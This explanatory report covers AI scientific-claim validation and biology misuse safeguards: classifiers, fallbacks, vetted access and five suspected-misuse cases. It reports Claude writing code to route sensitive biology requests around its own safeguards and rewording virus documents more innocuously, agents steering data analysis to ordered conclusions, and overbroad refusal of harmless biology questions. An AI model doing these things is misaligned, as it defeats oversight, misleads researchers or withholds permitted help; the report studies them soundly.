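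*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested whether AI critics reduce false discoveries. In a Propose-Critique-Falsify pipeline, agents criticize a proposed claim and try to falsify it before the system gives a verdict. The benchmark compared five leading language models in three domains: checking biomedical claims, interpreting synthetic statistical experiments and judging whether an idea is new. The main measure was the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted claims that are false. In the example of the 1,000 hypotheses, this rate is 54% after one test.

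The pipelines avoided false claims largely because their models often answered "uncertain" instead of giving a verdict, and the number of true claims they missed rose sharply. In many conditions the false discovery rate could not be calculated because the system accepted no claims. If 40 of 100 claims are true, a critic that answers "uncertain" every time makes no false discoveries, but it is useless to a laboratory because it also misses all 40 true claims.

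Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o erred in this direction. GPT-5.4 instead called nearly all claims valid, with a false discovery rate of 75%. That figure partly reflects the mix of claims, because a system that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the test. Self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly revises its own work, raised the false discovery rate of every model tested.

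Finding a flaw also seems to be a different skill from finding an answer. In Sinha et al. (2025), *Can Language Models Falsify?*, the best models found a counterexample for fewer than 9% of incorrect programs, although their ratings suggested that they could solve up to 48% of the same problems themselves. Models have become far better at programming since then, so the size of that gap is out of date. Even so, a laboratory that wants to use an AI critic should first test it on claims with known answers, and count the true claims it fails to accept as well as the false ones it accepts.

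### POPPER and the control of chance errors

*Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that better pipelines alone cannot remove these biases. Huang and colleagues' system, POPPER, is a partial counterexample. Language models design and run its tests, but a fixed statistical rule decides whether a hypothesis passes.

POPPER is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute its theories. The system tries to refute the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the proposed effect does not exist. One agent derives a measurable prediction and designs a test of it. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data but not the values, so it cannot tailor the test to patterns in the data. A second model checks that the test is relevant to the hypothesis. Another agent then writes the code, analyses the data and reports a p-value.

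Running several tests creates a problem. An agent that ran five independent tests and accepted a hypothesis whenever one p-value fell below 0.1 would pass 41% of false hypotheses. POPPER avoids this by turning each p-value into an *e-value*, a number by which it multiplies a running score. In the published example the formula is

e = 1/(2√p).

The score resembles the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler does not gain on average, and the chance of ever reaching ten dollars is at most 10%. POPPER therefore accepts a hypothesis when its score reaches 10. It can decide after each test whether to continue, and the 10% limit still holds.

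The example concerns the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signalling protein of the immune system.

| Test | p-value | Multiply by | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins of the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
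| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also change IL-2 activity? | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants in ZAP70 affect immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The multiplier for the third test is inferred from the published final score, which fits only if the missing result counted as a p-value of 1. Unsuccessful tests therefore lower the score, and an agent cannot raise it by discarding them.

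Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two smaller sets about gene regulation, one of them on IL-2. They set the limit on false approvals at 10%.

| Version | DiscoveryBench: false passed | DiscoveryBench: true passed | IL-2: false passed | IL-2: true passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full POPPER | 10.3% | 63.8% | 8.2% | 58.0% |
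| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 61.0% | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% | 74.1% | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| A language model estimates the strength of the evidence | 15.2% | 42.8% | 1.6% | 18.5% |

The full version of POPPER stayed close to its limit. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and does not account for stopping early. When a language model estimated the strength of the evidence, the system was too lenient on one set and far too strict on the other, much like the critics in *Propose, Critique, Falsify*.

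The choice of model still mattered under the fixed rule. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, POPPER passed 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses, because the mathematical guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid and the tests are relevant. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and judged that 77% followed strongly from the hypothesis, while the AI checker approved 85%. When Huang and colleagues analysed POPPER's failures, the most common causes were misread p-values (35.9%) and ineffective tests (28.1%). Hallucination accounted for 0.8%, so checking for invented facts would have caught almost none of the failures.

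Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also judged IL-2 hypotheses. Their error rates were similar to POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times as fast. With so few people, though, the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

The measured error rates capture errors due to chance better than errors due to bias. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of their data, which breaks up real relationships. But many false hypotheses in biology are accompanied by a real but misleading relationship. For example, ZAP70 and many IL-2 pathway genes are active in T cells, so their activity would rise together in any tissue rich in T cells, whether or not one regulates the other. A small p-value does not rule out this explanation.

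Even when a test reliably limits the share of false hypotheses that pass to 10%, most of the hypotheses it accepts can be false. With its IL-2 error rates, POPPER would pass 29 of the 50 true hypotheses in the opening example and 78 of the 950 false ones, so 27% of those it accepted would be true. On a set like DiscoveryBench, where half of the test hypotheses were true, 86% would be. A stricter limit would help with long lists of speculative ideas, but POPPER would miss more true ones. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work.

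### The case for adversarial experiments

POPPER's tests have so far only analyzed existing data. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that such analyses are not enough, and that an agent's findings in empirical science should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

Two AI agents analysed data from a US health survey, and each reached the conclusion it was told to reach. One was told to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods. The first reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second found no evidence of a link (p = 0.855).

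The results conflict less than they seem, because the second agent reported its figures per nanomole. Per 10 nanomoles, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect on a 27-point scale. The demonstration still shows how easily an agent can supply the conclusion its user wants, and a reader who saw only one of the reports would have little reason to suspect this.

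Fa and Culjak contrast this with programming. When an agent writes code, tests eliminate the versions that do not work, so repeated attempts tend to converge on a correct program. When an agent reanalyses the same health survey, each attempt can add another plausible explanation without eliminating any. For example, it may be impossible to tell from the data whether vitamin D improves mood or whether people with depression spend less time in the sun. A trial that gives vitamin D to randomly chosen people could distinguish between these explanations. *RSI for Science*, a paper on self-improving research agents, describes such physical tests as noisy, delayed, costly and sometimes destructive, unlike a program that checks a proof.

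Until an experiment is possible, Fa and Culjak want every AI-assisted claim to come with the best available attempt to refute it. Journals could require a runnable copy of the analysis and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main claim. Researchers used to have an excuse for skipping such work, since it took weeks and produced nothing publishable, but an agent can do it with almost as little effort as it did the original analysis.

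The proposal is sensible, but the vitamin D example shows that an agent told to refute a claim can choose an analysis too weak to find anything, then report that it failed to confirm the claim. A fair attempt therefore needs a plan that fixes the data and method in advance and states the smallest effect the analysis could detect.

Fa and Culjak expect that agents will eventually run experiments in automated laboratories. That would give agents new measurements, but someone would still have to check what the measurements mean, as the dispute over the A-Lab's materials showed.

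### The backlog of untested hypotheses

Requiring an experiment for every claim would soon overwhelm the available laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI agents have made hypotheses plentiful and cheap to produce, but that testing them is still slow and expensive.

One example shows why scientists still want to test ideas generated by AI. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates, and Google DeepMind's research agent, Co-Scientist, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to compare a scientist with an agent, and the developer selected this example. Still, scientists needed the laboratory tests to tell the good candidates from the bad.

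Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, and Google DeepMind expects the shortage to get worse as agents produce more hypotheses. But a longer list of untested hypotheses does not necessarily hurt a laboratory. If a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and the number it generates rises from 25 to 50, its backlog will grow by 30 a year instead of five, but it will still test 20. The laboratory benefits if the additional hypotheses include better ones and it can recognize them, but it is worse off if it picks at random from a longer, weaker list.

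Mo makes a much more dramatic forecast, that the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. Mo extrapolates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete and assumes that human capacity to check them stays constant. But longer tasks need not produce proportionally more claims, and AI can do some of the checking, so the figures deserve little weight.

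Cheap, imperfect tests are most useful for deciding what to test properly. Suppose a laboratory can test only 88 of the 1,000 hypotheses from the opening example. If it chooses at random, it will test four or five true ones and confirm three or four. If it tests the 88 that passed the first screen, it will confirm about 32. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), scientists are unlikely to spend money testing an AI-generated hypothesis without a good reason to expect a finding, and a screen with a known error rate can provide that reason.

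Mo proposes dividing the review of agents' work in a similar way. Software would check everything for consistency and basic statistical faults, people would inspect a random sample and anything flagged, and claims with serious consequences would get a full review. The random sample is important because it reveals what the automatic checks miss.

More laboratory capacity would help too. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds independent scientists to test hypotheses that agents helped produce. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated facilities. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that automated laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields.

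### The FDA's framework for AI evidence

The FDA's draft guidance for medicines, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), asks companies to match the amount of evidence for a model to the harm that a wrong answer could do. It assesses a model's *credibility*, meaning justified trust in its performance in one particular role, rather than its general quality.

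The FDA's main example is a fictional Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The FDA works through only the first three steps of this example, so the later entries in the table illustrate how a company might continue.

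| Step | What the company does | Drug A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines the question | Which participants can safely go without monitoring in hospital? |
| 2 | Defines the model's role, or *context of use* | The model predicts risk from laboratory values and other baseline data, and its prediction alone decides who goes home |
| 3 | Assesses the risk of relying on the model | High |
| 4 | Plans how to establish credibility | Set an acceptable error rate and choose test data from earlier trials |
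| 5 | Carries out the plan | Run the model on those data |
| 6 | Documents the results and any departures from the plan | Report every participant whom the model wrongly called low-risk |
| 7 | Decides whether the model is adequate for its role | Approve the role, restrict it or keep everyone in hospital |

The risk in step 3 combines two ratings. *Model influence* is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and *decision consequence* is the seriousness of a wrong decision. Both are high for Drug A, because the model's output alone determines who goes home and a participant could have the reaction far from medical help.

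A second example, Drug B, has a lower risk rating. An AI system examines images of every vial to check that it contains the right amount of medicine. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to a dosing error. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. The framework thus gives companies a reason to add independent evidence.

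In step 4, the company describes the model, the data used to build it, its training and its evaluation. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detail for high-risk models, and encourages companies to discuss the plan with the agency early. Getting enough test data can be a serious obstacle when the harm is rare. If Drug A's model labels 300 past participants as low-risk and none of them had the reaction, the true rate among such people could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 participants labeled low-risk with no reactions.

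The framework covers AI-generated information that supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, from animal studies to manufacturing and monitoring after approval. It excludes drug discovery, so it would not cover a report from an agent like Kosmos that suggests a new drug target, but it would apply if a company later used the agent's analysis as evidence of safety. It also excludes uses such as drafting a regulatory submission, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It is therefore unclear whether this exclusion would cover an AI system that invents a supporting study while drafting.

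Describing a model's inputs, outputs and error rate is straightforward when the model predicts one reaction from a fixed set of measurements. It is harder when an agent chooses its own sources and methods and writes a different report each time. A company could have the agent repeat many analyses with known answers, but the agent's score might not predict its accuracy on a new question.

The guidance is not binding and was still unfinished in mid-2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. No final version is known to have appeared since. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency announced ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. But the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, have since left, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports uncertainty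 about who leads its AI work. In November 2026 the FDA's web page on the subject still listed a regulatory framework as a key priority.

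## Data on refusals, fallbacks and vetted access

Validation does not stop someone from using a correct answer to cause harm, so developers also rely on classifiers, refusals, fallbacks and vetted access. Most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from the developers themselves, because they run the safeguards on their own systems and choose which results to publish.

### What happens to a flagged request

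Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and on its successor, Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every request, including everything the model reads, such as uploaded files, search results and notes from earlier conversations. A passage in a scientific paper can therefore set off a classifier even when the user's question about the paper is harmless.

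Fable answers unless a classifier flags the request, in which case the system normally passes it to a model from Anthropic's less capable Opus series. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back to Fable, but the earlier message may trigger the classifier again. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Companies that build software on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops without being passed to another model.

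Model refusals and classifiers work separately, so either can block a request that the other would allow.

A classifier can wrongly send a harmless request to the weaker model (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Developers can reduce false negatives by flagging anything that remotely resembles a harmful request, but this produces more false positives. False positives can also cost the user money. When the biology classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for that request and charges separately for the Opus answer. The charge for the stopped request is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

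### Harmful requests in 2025

Early tests mostly counted false negatives. For *SOSBench* (2025), Jiang, Ma and colleagues used language models to turn laws and regulations on dangerous materials and activities into 3,000 varied, realistic harmful requests that take scientific knowledge to answer. The requests cover six fields, including biology, chemistry and pharmacology. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to about half of them, and DeepSeek-R1 to about four in five.

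Both models are now old, so the figures show how weak refusals were in 2025 but are not an estimate for current systems. The benchmark also contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused every science question would have earned a perfect score. Anthropic's first safeguards for Fable 5 came close to refusing every biology question.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic's own assessments had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic released the model with almost all biology requests blocked, rather than delaying it for weeks or months to refine the classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later explained that the company did this so that people in other fields could use the model straight away.

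Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but put their average trigger rate at less than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users and all restricted subjects. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier stopped them all, the overall rate could still be below 5%, even though biologists would find the model useless for their work.

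Complaints followed quickly. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the system rerouted questions on biological and chemical research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and that the overblocking became a running joke. One observer remarked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* objected that such safeguards would keep people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework. These accounts show that the problem was real and annoying, but not how common it was in any group of users.

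### The August rewrite

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the classifier. The classifier's rules for separating allowed from restricted content are in a document the company calls its constitution. Staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable could now interpret laboratory results for patients, explain symptoms, help students and give more support to doctors.

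Professional research remained restricted. Fable still passed on requests about virology, toxicology, and the design of drugs and other molecules, and Anthropic advised against using it for biology research or drug development. The company also kept a safety margin by having the classifier block some requests that resemble dangerous ones, even though they are very probably harmless.

The 85% figure measures the drop in flagged requests, which makes the system more convenient for users, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests are still caught. Suppose a million biology requests include 100 harmful ones, and a very broad classifier flags 900,000 requests, including 99 of the harmful ones. A narrower classifier that flags 135,000 requests, or 85% fewer, might still catch 99 of the harmful ones, or only 50. The reduction would be 85% in either case.

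Anthropic also checked whether the new classifier missed harmful content. It reports that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figure. The published results therefore don't show whether the rewrite made the classifier better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones or mainly made it more lenient. The method makes the first explanation more likely, since detailed rules about harmless uses should help a classifier tell the two apart. Testing the classifier on the same set of harmful requests before and after the change would settle the question.

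Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. Its August announcement applied the figure to all biology fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two quantities would be nearly the same if most flagged requests were harmless and elementary, which is likely but not certain.

### What a fallback costs

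Anthropic found that on subjects where the classifiers fire, Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8, the model it fell back to at launch. This would be expected if Opus 4.8 was in effect answering the questions.

How much a user loses in a fallback depends on the gap in ability between the two models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5, which had by then become the fallback for biology, scored 29.0%. Each score had a standard error of about four points, so the difference is too small to show which model was better. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, but its biology requests still went to Opus 5. Anthropic's figures suggest that users lost considerably more from a fallback after that one release, although the test covers science in general and the restricted subjects may differ. Opus's answers may also contain more confident errors than Fable's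 would have, but the scores don't show whether they do. An on-screen notice tells users that the model has changed, and a careful reader could take it as a reason to check the answer more thoroughly.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, kept strong biology safeguards, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as the reason the company can offer the model to everyone. The main change for biologists was an expanded access programme for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point gap is an average over many kinds of science, so it is a poor measure of how much the safeguards hinder a virologist, for whom nearly every request may fall in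 a restricted field.

### GPT-Rosalind and vetting

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery that it launched on 16 April 2026. Only organisations that pass a review can use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). At first these were business customers in the United States, and early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. In September OpenAI ended the preview and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

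The conditions concern the applicant organisation more than the questions it asks the model. The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have a process for reporting misconduct, name a person responsible for safety, and restrict the model to approved staff who need it. The form on OpenAI's *Request access* page ends with an identity check that includes a government ID.

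GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of the general model GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences, followed in June. Unlike GPT-5.5, it was trained not to refuse advanced biology questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). It still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI uses automated monitors to block answers from its widely available models as they are being written, but does not do this for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It monitors use of the model for signs of abuse, and can ask a customer for an explanation or withdraw access.

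| Model | Who can use it | Advanced biology requests | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Safeguards block or limit help in risky areas | Classifiers |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Looser safeguards, designed for professional research | Vetting, with other safeguards still in place |
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | The model may refuse, and monitors can block an answer | Refusals and real-time blocking |
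| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Vetted organisations | The model answers, except when a request would help make a weapon | Vetting, with later review of use |

Vetting uses information about users that a classifier lacks. If a vaccine company with a safety committee and an anonymous account send the same question about a virus, a classifier given only the question has to treat them alike. But vetting depends on the organisation's honesty and its control over its own staff. One dishonest employee or stolen password gives an outsider access to a model with few other barriers. OpenAI's conditions on security and insider threats address this weakness, though the company has published no data on how well customers meet them.

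### Mythos for biomedical researchers

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, came later and began on a smaller scale. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants, and access was limited to a set of US organisations. Researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2. Approved biologists get the same model as the public, with safeguards adjusted for professional research, whereas GPT-Rosalind is a specialised model. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

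Approved scientists gain a good deal of ability in return. In one test, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations made the proteins and tested them in the laboratory. Nearly half of the designs attached to their targets, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic gives as typical for the field. The company selected this example, but the result comes from laboratory tests and does not depend on how persuasively the model described its designs.

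GPT-Rosalind's published gains are more modest. The first version beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model, on six of 11 tasks in a benchmark of biological research. In a test with unpublished RNA sequences, its submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does. But OpenAI counted the best of ten attempts, and a scientist with ten conflicting predictions has no answer key to show which is best. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on questions about real laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

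### Scepticism about weak ideas

A model that rarely refuses would be more useful if it also told scientists when an idea was poor. Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 describes training the model to do this or testing how often it rejects a weak hypothesis. The benchmarks mostly reward correct analysis and good decisions. These are related to scepticism, but a model can analyse a scientist's data correctly and still praise the bad hypothesis behind the analysis.

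The closest thing to a test of scepticism is one of OpenAI's checks for dangerous abilities. The model must pick the only design that works in the laboratory from five similar protein designs, all of which standard prediction software rates as plausible. Legitimate drug researchers would value this skill because it saves months of failed experiments, but OpenAI also counts it as a possible danger. The company would become concerned if a model reached 50% correct.

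In an exercise for Anthropic's assessment of biological risks, teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the model's system card. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that Mythos was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It treated minor variations on existing work as more original than they were, and cited papers that had only a shallow connection to the problem.

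Even a leading model, used by capable people, produced plans that experts considered unlikely to work. Loosening the safeguards does not fix this, because they were not blocking better answers. Vetted scientists who use Mythos get fewer interruptions, but they have to question its answers themselves.

### Five cases of suspected misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might support biological weapons. In most of them, the classifier did not block the work, and Anthropic stopped it later by banning accounts, though news coverage often described the cases as blocked.

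| Case | Work | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application to alter a virus in ways that could make it more harmful | The classifier blocked the requests |
| 2 | Planning and analysis for experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Classifiers on stronger models kept the work on Anthropic's weakest ones |
| 3 | A grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system | The classifier did not block it |
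| 4 | A collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with painkillers as a stated goal | The work went largely unblocked |
| 5 | The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The work went largely unblocked |

All five cases involved people in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, or services that accessed it for them. None used Fable or Mythos, so the cases do not test those models' safeguards. The third is relevant to fallbacks because it involved Opus 5, which takes over when Fable's biology classifier fires. A customer had Opus 5 draft the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistical plan. A fallback therefore reduces the help a user gets, but sometimes only slightly.

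Anthropic cites the first two cases as evidence that classifiers work in the areas they were built for. In the second, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's own estimate, which is plausible, is that the help was mostly clerical because the models were weak. The first case shows that a successful block can have limited effect. The platform through which the researchers reached Claude regained access within days of a ban. Its developer then routed sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude had written most of the code for this, on the premise that it would reduce excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit documents from the same virus research, which described the changes to the virus in more harmless terms.

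In the last two cases the classifier behaved as intended. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons capable of mass casualties, but the users in these cases were trained scientists working on new compounds. Venoms and toxins have produced useful medicines, so a rule that blocked such work would also block the search for new medicines.

#### Judging intent

None of the users in these cases said they wanted to hurt people. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It became suspicious of the first application partly because the work would be done at a military research institute. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. Both facts could be innocent, since armies study infectious diseases to protect their troops and scientists keep unpublished work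 confidential.

In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication and called the cases chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, was more cautious and told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

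Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy at George Mason University, thought the evidence could not show any link to a weapons programme (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). He would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's connections, the source of the funding, and other signs that the country has such a programme. He accepted that evading access controls might indicate secrecy, but thought it might also mean that scientists wanted the best available tool for their careers and lived in a country where access was restricted. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, found the cases compatible with the second explanation.

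The published facts support Koblentz's argument better than Weber's. Weber may be right about particular cases, but his description assumes something Anthropic says it could not establish. Anthropic also chose these five cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

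Even a researcher's sincere account of their work might not reveal its purpose. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research and would have passed a perfect lie detector test. If intent can belong to an institution rather than to the person typing, no classifier can detect it from a conversation, and vetting has to cover the institution as well as the applicant.

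### Why accuracy and safety from misuse can conflict

These safeguards do not make answers accurate. A refusal leaves any false belief behind the question uncorrected and may send the user to a less reliable source. A classifier screens for restricted subjects, so it would not normally flag an invented study about tomato plants. The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide had asked about a common chemical, and a weapons filter would probably not have flagged his question. If it had, a weaker model would have answered him.

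Better accuracy reduces those dangers, but it helps someone with a harmful plan as much as it helps a vaccine researcher. Errors compound over the steps of a laboratory procedure, as they do over an agent's run. If the success rate at each of ten independent steps rises from 80% to 95%, the chance that all ten succeed rises from about 11% to 60%. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological experiments and expects the risk to rise most sharply once the success rate at each step is already fairly high.

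Confident errors have therefore given some accidental protection against misuse. Someone working in secret may be even less able to notice them than the novices in the laboratory trial, since an honest person can ask a colleague or supplier for help. Better calibration would also weaken this protection, because a malicious user could tell which steps to check.

Keeping models inaccurate for safety's sake would be a mistake. Their errors also reach patients, students and scientists, who vastly outnumber people planning an attack, and the protection those errors provide shrinks as models improve. Deliberately false answers on restricted subjects would be worse, because most flagged requests are probably harmless and an honest user would have no way of knowing that the answer was false. An open refusal at least lets that user look elsewhere.

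A more promising course is to improve accuracy in general and restrict a small set of subjects. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 offers a little evidence that a model's abilities can improve unevenly. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all of OpenAI's biological and chemical risk tests except virology troubleshooting. OpenAI notes that it had not trained the model specifically in virology. But the other scores held steady or rose, so extra training in ordinary biology may well strengthen some dangerous abilities along with the useful ones.

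### Broad access or restriction

Supporters of broad access emphasize its benefits. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that AI could greatly speed up the discovery of treatments over the coming decades, and that the case for restricting it could also lead to harsh rules on biotechnology that people already use. Anthropic itself regards biology and medicine as the field where AI can do the most good. If a better model would have helped a laboratory find a drug a year earlier, the delay harms patients, although nobody can identify them.

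Vetting favours large organisations. A large drug company already has compliance staff, access controls and a person responsible for safety. A small university group, a student or a scientist in a poor country may have a good idea but lack all of these. Access can also depend on governments. Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 for a time, and restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

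Restrictions by one company may also achieve little if others answer the same questions. The platform in the first of Anthropic's five cases was designed around that possibility, although it is unknown whether the other models gave useful help. Anthropic also reports that several Chinese laboratories have trained their own models on large numbers of Claude's answers, a process called *distillation*. Such a model can acquire some of Claude's abilities but, Anthropic warns, not its safeguards.

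The case for restriction is that a false positive may waste an hour of a scientist's time, while a single false negative could in principle contribute to a great many deaths. Anthropic gave this reason for blocking nearly all biology at first. Weber wants only trusted researchers to have models with such abilities, because he considers it vital to keep the models from states that develop prohibited weapons. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Volz that legitimate-looking research lets malicious users "hide in plain sight".

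This argument is strongest for the few subjects in which one success could cause a catastrophe, and it weakens as restrictions cover more subjects. Blocking questions about blood tests did almost nothing for security, so the August rewrite was probably an improvement even if the classifier now misses slightly more. Restrictions on virology and toxicology are harder to judge because they hinder medical research, and the danger they prevent depends on how much the model would have added to what a trained person could already do.

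Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could add a lot comes from its own tests, and outsiders have had little opportunity to check such claims. *Review of the CB risk determination* assessed how Anthropic judged the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1. It found that the company had disclosed no independent evaluation of those risks, although it had given outside organisations a nearly final version of the model to test for other risks. The review recommended an independent evaluation because Anthropic's judgment relied largely on subjective evidence. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the next level of biological risk, but wanted to know what score would have meant that it did.

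US law does not require these tests or safeguards. In a post that Gounder quotes, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with finding and publishing the five cases and pointed out that both efforts were voluntary. A company under commercial pressure could loosen a classifier and announce only the fall in false positives. An outside evaluator could make that harder by testing each version on the same confidential set of harmless and harmful requests and publishing the error rates for both kinds.
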